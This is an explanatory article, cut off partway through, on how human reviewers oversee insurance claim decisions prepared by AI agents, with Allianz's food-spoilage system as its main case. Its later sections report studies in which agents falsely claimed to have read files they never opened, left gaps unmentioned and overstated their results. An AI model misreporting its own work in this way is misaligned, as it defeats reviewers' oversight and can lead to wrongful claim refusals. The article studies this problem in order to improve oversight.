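# Human review of claim decisions prepared by AI agents

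## What the reviewer receives and decides

A claim decision is a decision to pay, reduce or refuse an insurance or benefit claim. The term also covers prior authorization, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. Insurance News' *Breach breakdown* reports that the 45 companies that subscribe to Australia's General Insurance Code received 5.7 million claims in the 2024–25 financial year and accepted 4.5 million. Traditionally, one claims handler both researched the claim and decided it. Some insurers now use AI agents for the research. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as database searches and document readers. It checks the policy, reads the documents, works out an answer and passes the result to a human reviewer, who decides whether to approve it. The value of that approval depends on what the agent gives the reviewer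 and what the reviewer can do with it.

### Project Nemo

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025. It handles only claims for food that spoils when bad weather cuts power to a refrigerator. Standard home contents policies typically cover this loss, and Nemo's threshold is A$500. The claims arrive in bursts after a storm, when claims staff are busy with more complicated damage.

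Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer through the system. Laura, in Adelaide, loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees its data security. The coverage agent verifies that her policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, and the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim. The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent works out an amount and reports it to the planner. Finally, the audit agent reviews the process and sends a summary of all the agents' decisions to a person, who decides on the payment.

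The reviewer therefore reads an account of the work written by the seventh agent, the audit agent. If the weather agent made a mistake, the reviewer learns of it from that account or by investigating. Allianz does not state whether the reviewer can also open the underlying records. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz Two Use Cases*, a trade analysis, says the audit agent creates "a complete audit trail", but Allianz's own description mentions only a summary.

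Allianz gives two figures for speed, but neither measures the review itself. The first is that the process takes less than five minutes from when Laura files until the final human review, which excludes the time the reviewer spends. The second is that the system has cut processing and settlement time by 80%, which covers the whole claim, including waiting. Thomas Baach of Allianz Technology explains that a food claim used to take four days or more because the claims teams were concentrating on harder cases, so a good part of the saving is probably time that claims used to spend in a queue.

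The 80% figure is also less certain than it looks. A later Allianz article, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, gives the old processing time as around seven days and the new one as less than a day. Announcing an industry award in April, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote that it had piloted the system in Australia and that the system "has the potential to reduce" average times by around 80%. This is a projection, whereas the parent company had claimed the cut as a result. Like the parent company, Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* reported the cut as achieved, although it called the project a trial and a pilot.

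None of these accounts gives the time a reviewer spends on a claim, the override rate (the share of all packages, right or wrong, in which the reviewer departs from the proposed action) or the number of errors that reviewers have caught. Insurers can publish at least figures on review time. Hollard, another insurer in Australia, has claimed that AI-written claim summaries cut the time a person needs to review a claim by 70%, and in some cases save 25 to 35 minutes, according to iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*. These figures don't show how well reviewers catch errors, which is more important, since a person can read a summary faster and miss more.

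Allianz says it sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, trains employees to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations, and uses management dashboards to compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. How much the dashboards can show depends on what Allianz counts as an outcome, which it does not specify. If the outcome is the decision the reviewer approved, a reviewer who approves every AI recommendation will produce perfect agreement, even when the recommendations are wrong. If the outcome includes successful complaints or a second handler's independent decision, the comparison can expose errors.

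In the Australian arrangement, a person sees each claim before Allianz pays it, but the company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with full automation. Staff there carry out regular sample checks, according to Allianz's *Top questions and answers on responsible use of AI* (2026). Allianz applies the phrase "human in the loop" to all its AI applications, so the phrase covers both arrangements.

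### Findings, procedures and a staged action

The reviewer receives a package containing the agent's findings, its account of the procedures it followed, and the action it proposes.

Findings are statements about the claim, such as that the policy was active on the day, that a storm crossed the suburb, or that the loss comes to A$250. Procedures are statements about the agent's work, such as that it searched the weather records or compared the claim with earlier ones. A staged action is a payment, letter or refusal that is ready to take effect once the reviewer approves it.

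The reviewer can check a finding by opening the policy or looking up the weather. Statements about what the agent did are harder to check because the claim file holds no evidence for or against them. For those, the reviewer needs the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls and their results. Software logs the trace as the agent works, whereas the agent itself writes the summary of its checks and findings, and agents sometimes report checks they never made. The summary may cover a weather check in two words, but a full trace would include the query the agent sent and what the database returned.

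In January 2026 Allianz and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that they were developing systems to "log every decision, rationale, and data source". The log of data sources is part of the trace, but a logged rationale is closer to a summary if the agent writes it. The announcement mentions the Australian food claims system as an earlier success but does not connect it with the new logs.

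The staged action also changes the reviewer's work. A handler who refuses a claim without a prepared letter has to write to the customer and explain why, which is a small check on whether the handler has a reason. A reviewer who receives a finished letter can approve it without going through that check.

### Deciding a claim and reviewing a decision

A handler who decides a claim from scratch starts with the claim form, without knowing the answer. They work out which facts matter and look them up. If something is odd (say, the street lost power on a calm day), the handler has to deal with it before deciding.

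The reviewer receives a decision that the agent has already prepared. The agent has chosen what to look up and what to mention, and the reviewer decides only whether there is a reason to stop the decision. If the agent left out a fact, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted.

This arrangement also has benefits. An agent can run the same checks on every A$250 claim, including checks that a tired handler would have skipped in the week after a cyclone, and a reviewer who trusts the routine parts has more attention for the rest. Whether reviewers use their attention that way is an empirical question.

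The difficulty is older than AI. The General Insurance Code Governance Committee, in *Many claims denied for wear and tear issues, subsequently overturned* (2023), reported on how Australian insurers handled home claims in 2021–22. Insurers often commission outside experts to assess a claim, and 45% of the expert assessments recommended a decision. The committee's chair, Veronique Ingram, said that in too many cases insurers had denied a claim on the recommendation of an expert whose report did not sufficiently justify the assessment. More than half of the denials rested on exclusions for poor maintenance or wear and tear, and nearly half of those denials were later overturned in the customer's favour. (It is unclear from the committee's release whether that last share is of all such denials or only of those that drew a complaint.) The experts were people, so the figures don't show how often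 a reviewer would approve an agent's poor package. The arrangement is the same, though, in that the person responsible receives a report with a recommendation and adopts the recommendation without asking whether the report supports it.

A reviewer with a package in front of them has five options:

- Approve. The staged action takes effect as it stands.
- Amend. The reviewer changes part of it, such as the amount or the reason in the letter, and then lets it go.
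- Return. The reviewer sends the package back for more work: another search, a missing receipt, a question to the customer.
- Refuse. The reviewer rejects the proposed action and puts the opposite decision in its place. Where the agent has staged a refusal, refusing the package means paying the claim.
- Escalate. The reviewer passes the case to someone with more experience or authority.

Nemo includes the last option for potential rejections. Returning a case is roughly comparable to extending the review time in American prior authorization, where a federal regulation requires many insurers to publish the share of requests they approved after an extension.

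Approval takes the least effort of the five options because it closes the case, while each of the others requires the reviewer to give a reason, search for information or take up a colleague's time. When many claims are waiting after a storm, this difference puts pressure on reviewers to approve.

Rubber-stamping is approval that does not depend on the package's content, so the reviewer would have approved a wrong package too. It is hard to spot from outside because it is defined by what the reviewer would have done. Review time is unreliable evidence, since a handler with twenty years' experience may take in a short summary in ten seconds and would still have stopped at a bad one, while another reviewer may keep the screen open for five minutes and approve whatever is on it. A low override rate is also weak evidence, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate agent will seldom have reason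 to override it. The direct way to detect rubber-stamping is to watch what the reviewer does with a package that is wrong.

### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

A package can be wrong in two ways, and a different party bears the loss in each. If the insurer pays a claim it did not owe, it loses the money, which is a few hundred dollars in a food claim. The insurer has the payment records and a strong reason to look for such mistakes.

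If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the household loses the money and the insurer's accounts look slightly better. The mistake comes to light only if someone objects, and most people do not. In the Australian home insurance figures for 2021–22, about a quarter of denied claims led to a complaint, some 11,000 in all. ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, also reviewed 11 general insurers in 2024 and found that insurers were failing to identify one in six customer complaints.

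Customers of American health insurers appeal much less often. KFF, a health policy research organisation, examined plans sold on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied about 85 million of 451 million claims for care from providers in their own networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of those denials, or roughly three in a thousand, and insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of appeals. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 51% of respondents were unsure whether they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 40% believed they did.

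Appeals of prior authorization denials succeed more often. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people in the federal Medicare programme. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these plans' prior authorization denials, and 80.7% of those appeals partly or fully overturned the denial, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. In 2025, the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace plans, according to figures KFF collected in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

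The 80.7% figure probably overstates the error rate of all denials, because people who appeal are likely to have better cases than people who do not. KFF also points out that an overturned denial may mean only that the first request lacked a document. Still, some of the 88.5% who did not appeal very likely had good cases, and the insurer does not learn which ones. KFF reports that federal inspectors have suggested a reason why Medicare Advantage plans reverse themselves more often than the others. When such a plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may give the plan a reason to look closely before upholding it.

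These percentages come from health plans, which involve larger sums and a different appeals system, so they do not transfer to claims for spoiled food. The asymmetry does transfer, and it may well be worse for small claims, since few households will fight for long over the contents of a freezer. A staged refusal therefore deserves more suspicion than a staged payment of the same size, because a later check may recover a wrong payment, while the reviewer may be the last person to look at a wrong refusal.

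### An invented claim

The following case is invented. The insurer has no name, and nothing in the case describes how Nemo or any other real system behaves.

A household claims A$420 for food that spoiled in a 20-hour power cut. The insurer's agent sends a reviewer its package, with the one-line summary "policy active; cover confirmed; weather check completed, no matching event; no fraud signs". The package also contains a staged action, a letter refusing the claim. Unlike Allianz, which routes refusals to its most experienced handlers, this insurer sends them to whichever reviewer is free.

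Most of that line states findings. Only "weather check completed" plainly describes a procedure, though "cover confirmed" implies that the agent consulted the policy. The refusal depends entirely on "no matching event". The policy covers food that spoils because of severe weather, so without severe weather there is nothing to pay, even though the policy is active and includes the cover. The reviewer can follow that reasoning from the screen, and the letter is consistent with the summary.

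Whether "no matching event" is true is a separate question. The household reports 20 hours without power, and the summary doesn't mention the power cut. The two don't necessarily conflict, because power fails for reasons other than weather, and the household may be mistaken about the day. The package does contain a fault, but its wording doesn't reveal it. If the reviewer returns the package and asks for the weather evidence, the household waits a little longer for an answer. If the reviewer approves it, the letter goes out, and the insurer will probably hear no more about the claim unless the household complains.

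## How much error a review can catch

A reviewer stops a wrong package only if something on the screen reveals the error and the reviewer notices it. This reference uses its own simplified model to treat these two conditions separately. The model's numbers are invented because insurers do not publish the real ones.

Let *e* be the share of packages that are wrong, *v* the share of wrong packages whose error is visible in what the reviewer sees, and *a* the chance that the reviewer catches a visible error. The detection rate, the share of wrong packages that the reviewer stops, is *v* × *a*. The wrong packages that get through review make up *e*(1 − *v* × *a*) of all packages.

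### Diligence and access to evidence

If *e* = 5%, 50 of every 1,000 packages are wrong. If *v* = 0.4, the error is visible in 20 of them, and if *a* = 0.5, the reviewer stops 10 of those 20 and approves the other 40 wrong packages. The review cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%.

More careful reading would not have found 30 of the 40 errors that got through, because they were never visible to the reviewer.

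| Change | *v* | *a* | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| More careful reviewer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18 | 32 |
| More evidence on the screen | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 22 | about 28 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 40 | about 10 |

*v* and *a* have the same role in the formula. In the table, better evidence helps more than greater diligence only because *v* started lower and had more room to rise. If reviewers could see everything but paid little attention, greater diligence would help more. Reviewers can raise *a* themselves by reading more carefully, but they usually can't raise *v*, because they don't decide what the agent puts in the package and can't open a trace that the insurer has not made available. If *v* stays at 0.4, even a reviewer who caught every visible error would stop only 20 of the 50.

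The two numbers also affect each other. An insurer can raise *v* by attaching the full trace to every package, but the reviewer then has much more to read, so *a* will probably fall. If *v* rises to 0.9 and *a* falls to about 0.22, the detection rate is 20%, the same as with the shorter package.

In the invented food claim, the reason for refusal is "no matching event". If the agent had searched the weather records for the wrong suburb, the summary would read the same, and the error would belong with the 30 invisible ones. Adding the agent's query to the package would make the error visible, but the reviewer would still have to compare the suburb in the query with the address on the claim.

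The model is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it, and it counts wrong payments and wrong refusals as equally serious. An insurer that wanted to rely on the model would estimate the two kinds of error separately.

### The limits of override rates

The override rate is convenient because an insurer can calculate it from records it already keeps, without knowing which packages were wrong, but this also limits what the rate can show. Suppose for now that reviewers never stop a sound package. Of the 1,000 packages, a rubber stamp approves 100%, the reviewer in the example 99%, and a perfect reviewer 95%. Only one percentage point separates a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors from one who catches none. A perfect reviewer would also approve 99% if the agent were wrong 1% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the insurer would need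 to know *e*, and an insurer that knew which packages were wrong would have little need for the override rate.

Real reviewers also stop some sound packages. If the reviewer stops 2% of the 950 sound ones, that adds 19 stops to the 10 correct ones. The override rate nearly triples, to 2.9%, but the number of errors caught stays at 10. Stopping 29 packages at random would give the same override rate and catch only one or two errors.

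*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when their own differs from it. It then compares the real person with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the AI's recommendation exactly as often, but in the best cases. The difference between their payoffs, called discrimination loss, comes entirely from accepting the AI's recommendation in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is measured separately, as the payoff lost by accepting it too often or too rarely. The random stopper and the reviewer have the same override rate, so the difference between them is in discrimination loss.

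To calculate these figures, researchers need the answer each person reached before seeing the AI's. Reviewers who open a finished package usually haven't reached their own answer first, so an insurer cannot calculate the figures from its approval logs.

In the same framework, Guo and colleagues compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the information they had, which is fairer to reviewers than judging them in hindsight. Where nothing in that information pointed to an error, the rational decision-maker would also have approved the package. Researchers more commonly define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. By that standard, the reviewer over-relied on the agent in all 40 of the wrong packages that got through.

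A falling override rate is a reason to investigate, but little more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, which could mean that they are deferring to it. But if the agent improves and *e* falls from 5% to 2.5%, correct overrides halve with no change in the reviewer. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, which avoids this problem because the insurer then knows which packages are wrong. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming to score well on the measure.

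False alarms also make the reviewer less willing to stop packages. In the example, 19 of the 29 stops are mistaken. Each mistaken stop delays a customer and may take up a colleague's time, and the reviewer finds out about it fairly soon. The reviewer may never hear about the 40 wrong packages that went through, and so learns from experience that stopping a package is usually a waste of time.

That lesson may be false. Catching ten errors is worth 19 needless checks whenever a missed error does more than about twice the harm of a needless check, and wrongly losing A$420 surely harms a household more than twice as much as a short delay. But the trade-off gets worse as the agent improves. At *e* = 1%, the same reviewer catches 2 errors and wrongly stops about 20 sound packages, so only about one stop in eleven is justified.

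### Rare errors and divided attention

The classic account of why reviewers miss errors they could have seen comes from industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who once controlled a process by hand and now watch a computer do it. Citing vigilance studies dating back to 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor an automatic system well if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants traditionally made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

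The half-hour limit does not apply directly to claim review, because a plant operator watches a display that hardly changes, whereas a claim reviewer gets a new package every few minutes and has to respond to each one. The logbook is a closer comparison, because clicking "approve" is also a required response that a reviewer can give without taking in the amount or the reason.

Bainbridge also argued that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they develop working knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. A reviewer who spent ten years deciding food claims knows that the street-level outage map is sometimes wrong. Someone who has only ever reviewed packages may not know to doubt it, so *a* could fall over the years even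 if reviewers stay alert.

She also described a deeper difficulty in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Checking an A$420 food claim is possible but expensive, because the claim package doesn't change during the review and any trained handler could work out the answer from scratch given enough time.

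Her argument is about the quality of the monitoring, so it doesn't follow that a better agent leads to more errors overall. If *e* falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewer gets so bored that *a* drops to zero, 10 wrong packages in 1,000 get through, compared with 40 before. The household is better off on average. The danger is that the insurer still counts the review as a safeguard, but the reviewer won't catch the added errors when a new policy wording or a changed weather database pushes the error rate back up.

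Boredom isn't necessary for any of this. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experimental literature on complacency, roughly the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, together with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or despite contrary evidence. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. That is a fair description of a claims office after a storm, where the food claims arrive already worked out and are the obvious place to save attention. This is partly sensible, since an hour spent on a collapsed roof probably does more good. (Experiments have measured how far a machine's recommendation sways people, and those results need separate treatment.)

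Time pressure has a similar effect. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School who studies government use of algorithms, gave the example of people who oversee an algorithm that can ban Gmail accounts (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). He said they have many cases to get through on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at making such decisions anyway. Reviewers' ability matters as much as the time they have, because extra time helps only those who know how to use it.

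### When checking costs as much as doing

Even an alert, well-trained reviewer may decide a check isn't worth making. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

To verify every finding in a spoiled-food claim, a reviewer would have to open the policy, search the weather records and read the household's list of spoiled food. The reviewer would then be doing the work a claim handler used to do, and also reading the package the agent prepared. Much of the time an agent saves therefore comes from checks the reviewer chooses not to repeat.

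Some findings take much less time to confirm than to discover. If the agent reports that a storm crossed the suburb at 4 pm and links to the record, the reviewer can confirm it in seconds. If the agent reports that it found no matching event, it has no record to link to, so the reviewer would have to repeat the search and consider whether a different date or a neighbouring weather station would have given another answer. Refusals often rest on something the agent did not find, such as an event or a receipt, so the packages most in need of a check can take the longest to check.

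Suppose that repeating the weather search takes six minutes and always exposes the error if there is one. When 5% of packages are wrong, the reviewer repeats 20 searches for every error found, which takes two hours. When 1% are wrong, finding one error takes ten hours. An insurer is unlikely to pay for ten hours of work to correct one decision about the contents of a freezer. That may be rational for the insurer, but the household has no say in the choice.

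The insurer can make the check easier to justify by shortening it. If the package shows the agent's weather query beside the address and date on the claim, the reviewer can compare two lines instead of searching for six minutes. This would expose a search for the wrong suburb, but not a gap in the weather database itself.

### More packages than people can read

According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents also produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than their overseers can meaningfully review them. People who must keep approving these steps develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Reviewing only the final output doesn't solve the problem, the paper argues, because it misses many of the errors. In the model, reviewing everything lowers *a*, and reviewing only the final output lowers *v*.

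*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Its example of a system under a single organisation's control is an internal claims-processing pipeline. An insurer running such a pipeline governs every agent in it, so it can decide how fast packages reach the reviewers and what each package contains without anyone else's agreement. It would need that agreement if agents from several companies were dealing with one another.

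After a storm, the number of claims can limit how long reviewers spend on each one. If agents prepare 3,000 food claims overnight (an invented figure) and ten reviewers have seven working hours each, they have 84 seconds per package. If they insist on six minutes, the work takes them more than four days, and the queue that the agents removed returns at the review stage. The insurer can hire more people or let some customers wait, so high volume doesn't make careful review impossible. But the insurer bought the system largely for its speed, so reviewers will be under pressure to keep to 84 seconds.

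Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents comes from software development, and only some of it applies to claim review. They describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A reviewer who reads "weather check completed" as proof of a proper check is taking a similar shortcut. A food claim package is easier to review in one respect, because it is short and finished, while a developer may have to follow a long plan that changes as the agent carries it out. But software can be tested, whereas deciding what a policy covers is much closer to legal work. Reid and colleagues observe that agents struggle most in fields without immediate verification, such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the result.

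Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. This argument is weaker for a narrow, repetitive task. Reviewers of food claims could learn quite quickly where an agent tends to go wrong, but only if someone tells them which of their approvals were mistakes.

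The paper also describes a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, training can favour whatever gets approved, including confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The share of errors that reviewers can see could then fall without anyone intending it. The paper predicts this effect but does not measure it in claims work. An insurer can also avoid it by not using approvals as training data.

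### Deterrence and responsibility

Even if all of this is true, someone could still want to keep the reviewer, because catching ten errors is better than catching none. A review might also deter errors it would not catch, and it leaves a named person responsible for each decision.

Deterrence works on people who mind being caught. An outside expert who writes poor reports risks their reputation if the insurer sends back one report in five. An agent has no such concern, so review reduces its errors only if somebody uses the caught errors to repair it. Suppose the 10 caught errors all have the same cause, and correcting it also removes the 10 visible errors that the reviewer missed. Then *e* falls from 5% to 3%. The remaining 30 errors are all invisible, however, so *v* is now zero and the reviewer can't catch any of them. Repairs guided by review remove the kinds of error that reviewers can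 see, so an insurer that looked only at its reviewers' findings would wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped making errors.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a problem that applies to the claim about responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technical system's reputation.

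One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which turned the fault into a partial meltdown. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Management had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

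Elish argues that responsibility settled on the operators out of proportion to their control, though she doesn't claim they made no mistakes. She works from a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her study can't show how often this happens, and reviewing claims differs from running a reactor. Still, the reviewer in the model is in a similar position. Their name is on all 40 wrong packages that got through, but 30 of those contained no visible sign of the error. It makes sense to hold the reviewer responsible for the other 10, but responsibility for the 30 belongs with whoever decided what the package would contain.

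Green (2021) argues that a weak review can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They often override an algorithm when it is right, and they have incentives to approve its output without checking it. The policies still give agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms, and they shift blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

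Human review can lead to more wrong decisions than no review if an agency overestimates how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose a benefit agency tolerates wrong decisions in 1% of cases and believes its reviewers catch 90% of errors. It will accept an AI agent that is wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewers catch only 20% of errors, 8% of decisions will be wrong. Without reviewers, the agency would have insisted on an agent with an error rate of 1%, or used no agent. An agency that knew the true detection rate could keep its reviewers and still choose a safe agent.

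Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. That justification would then need democratic review and approval by the public. A benefit agency would therefore have to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before relying on their review. A private insurer has no electorate to approve its justification, but a regulator could require the same evidence.

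## Tests of whether agents report their own checks accurately

Reviewers judge a package largely by the agent's own account of its work. In the invented food claim, "weather check completed" is the only evidence on the screen that the agent looked at the weather. Several research groups have tested such accounts by comparing them with the agent's trace. Almost all of these tests come from software development and document review, and none uses an insurer's claim packages, so the percentages don't transfer to claims work. The same kinds of false statement probably occur there, though, since an insurer's agent also makes a series of lookups and then writes a short text about them.

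### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. It has five tasks in which an agent reviews a large folder of files and writes a one-page brief. Two tasks use documents: vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and turning a software team's backlog of 519 documents into a plan for its next stretch of work. The other three use code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). In the prompts, the researchers put no pressure on the agent to cut corners and asked it to report how it had scoped its review. Each of the proprietary models could fit a whole folder in its working context, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it skipped files.

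The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran in their makers' command-line tools. The other four were open-weight and shared one tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used a mechanical rule to determine whether an agent had touched a file. For each file, they listed the lines that occur in no other file in the folder, and they counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool call. It didn't matter whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it together with fifty others. Seeing a filename in a directory listing did not count, nor did running a command that processed the file without displaying it. For example, one agent compiled all 221 modules of the payments service, but this displayed none of their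 text, so it did not count as touching them.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and gave each incomplete run one of three labels. In an *admission*, the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything. In an *omission*, it neither disclosed the gap nor claimed full coverage. In an *explicit overclaim*, it claimed to have read files in full although it had never touched at least one of them.

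| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one required file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, through either omission or explicit overclaiming. About 55% of the 1,140 reports were therefore misleading about their coverage.

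Some agents greatly overstated what they had read. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 payment modules and reported reading every one, adding "not a sample". Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement in the report may be true. The agent that compiled the 221 modules correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all of them, but didn't mention that it had left 85 unopened. In another run, Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its findings.

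The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained an explicit overclaim. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%. An insurer that tested only for false statements would have rated Grok among the most honest of the twelve models.

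### Missed defects and delegated work

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of these defects, about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. This was probably because the agents hadn't read the relevant text, rather than because the false claim made them worse at finding defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Runs with an admission missed an even larger share, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But a user who reads an admission knows that the review is incomplete, instead of being told that it is complete.

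Even the runs that touched every file missed about a third of the defects, and 17.8% of those runs read less than half of the lines. Some agents also read a defect without reporting it. When the researchers gave a model one faulty proof on its own, the runs that certified it had restated the faulty step in its correct form and then reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. If they are right, an insurer's agent that knows how home policies usually word an exclusion could report the usual wording when the customer's policy says something else.

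One possible remedy is to divide the work among several agents, as Allianz's food claims system does. In a second experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents that the first agent gives part of the job. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of those with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The Claude models accounted for this rise, while the GPT models were already close to 100%.

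Delegation still reduced the total number of misleading reports, from 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review did have gaps, the report was less likely to disclose them. An agent that combines other agents' results has to either trust their accounts of what they read or check them. The audit agent in Allianz's system has a similar job, though the agents it audits each do a different kind of check on one small claim, while the subagents in the experiment divided up a large folder.

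### What OverclaimBench can support

The tasks are demanding file reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. A spoiled-food claim consists of a form, a policy and perhaps a receipt, so an agent has much less to skip. The tasks are closer to a claim for disability or a long hospital stay, with hundreds of pages of records that the reviewer hopes to avoid reading in full. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

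The 67.9% figure is conservative because it uses a lenient measure, whether the agent touched a file. A stricter measure would have found more incomplete runs, since only 19.3% of all runs read every line. An agent may have good reason to search a folder selectively, so leaving a file unopened isn't always poor work. The labels count against the agent only if it then conceals the gap.

The AI judge is a weaker part of the method. It decided which reports were misleading, though not which files an agent touched. When it judged every incomplete run eight times, it gave the same label all eight times in 91.1% of cases, and the headline rates moved by less than a percentage point. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that a person would have chosen the same labels. The judge also came from the same model family as three of the models it was judging.

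Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. If the graders who reward a model see only a convincing final report, they cannot tell whether the model did the work it describes, and an honest admission of partial coverage may earn a lower score. (Mitchell and colleagues predicted a similar effect if developers train agents on approvals.) OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The study did not directly test whether training causes the problem.

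### Real work with an inflated result

OverclaimBench covers only agents' statements about which files they read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines every kind of claim in reports that developers received during ordinary work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents.

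The researchers first classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. It had misdescribed what it observed in 13.3%, given a faulty technical explanation in 12.4%, and credited a result to the wrong source, object or version in 8.3%. A few claims fell into more than one category.

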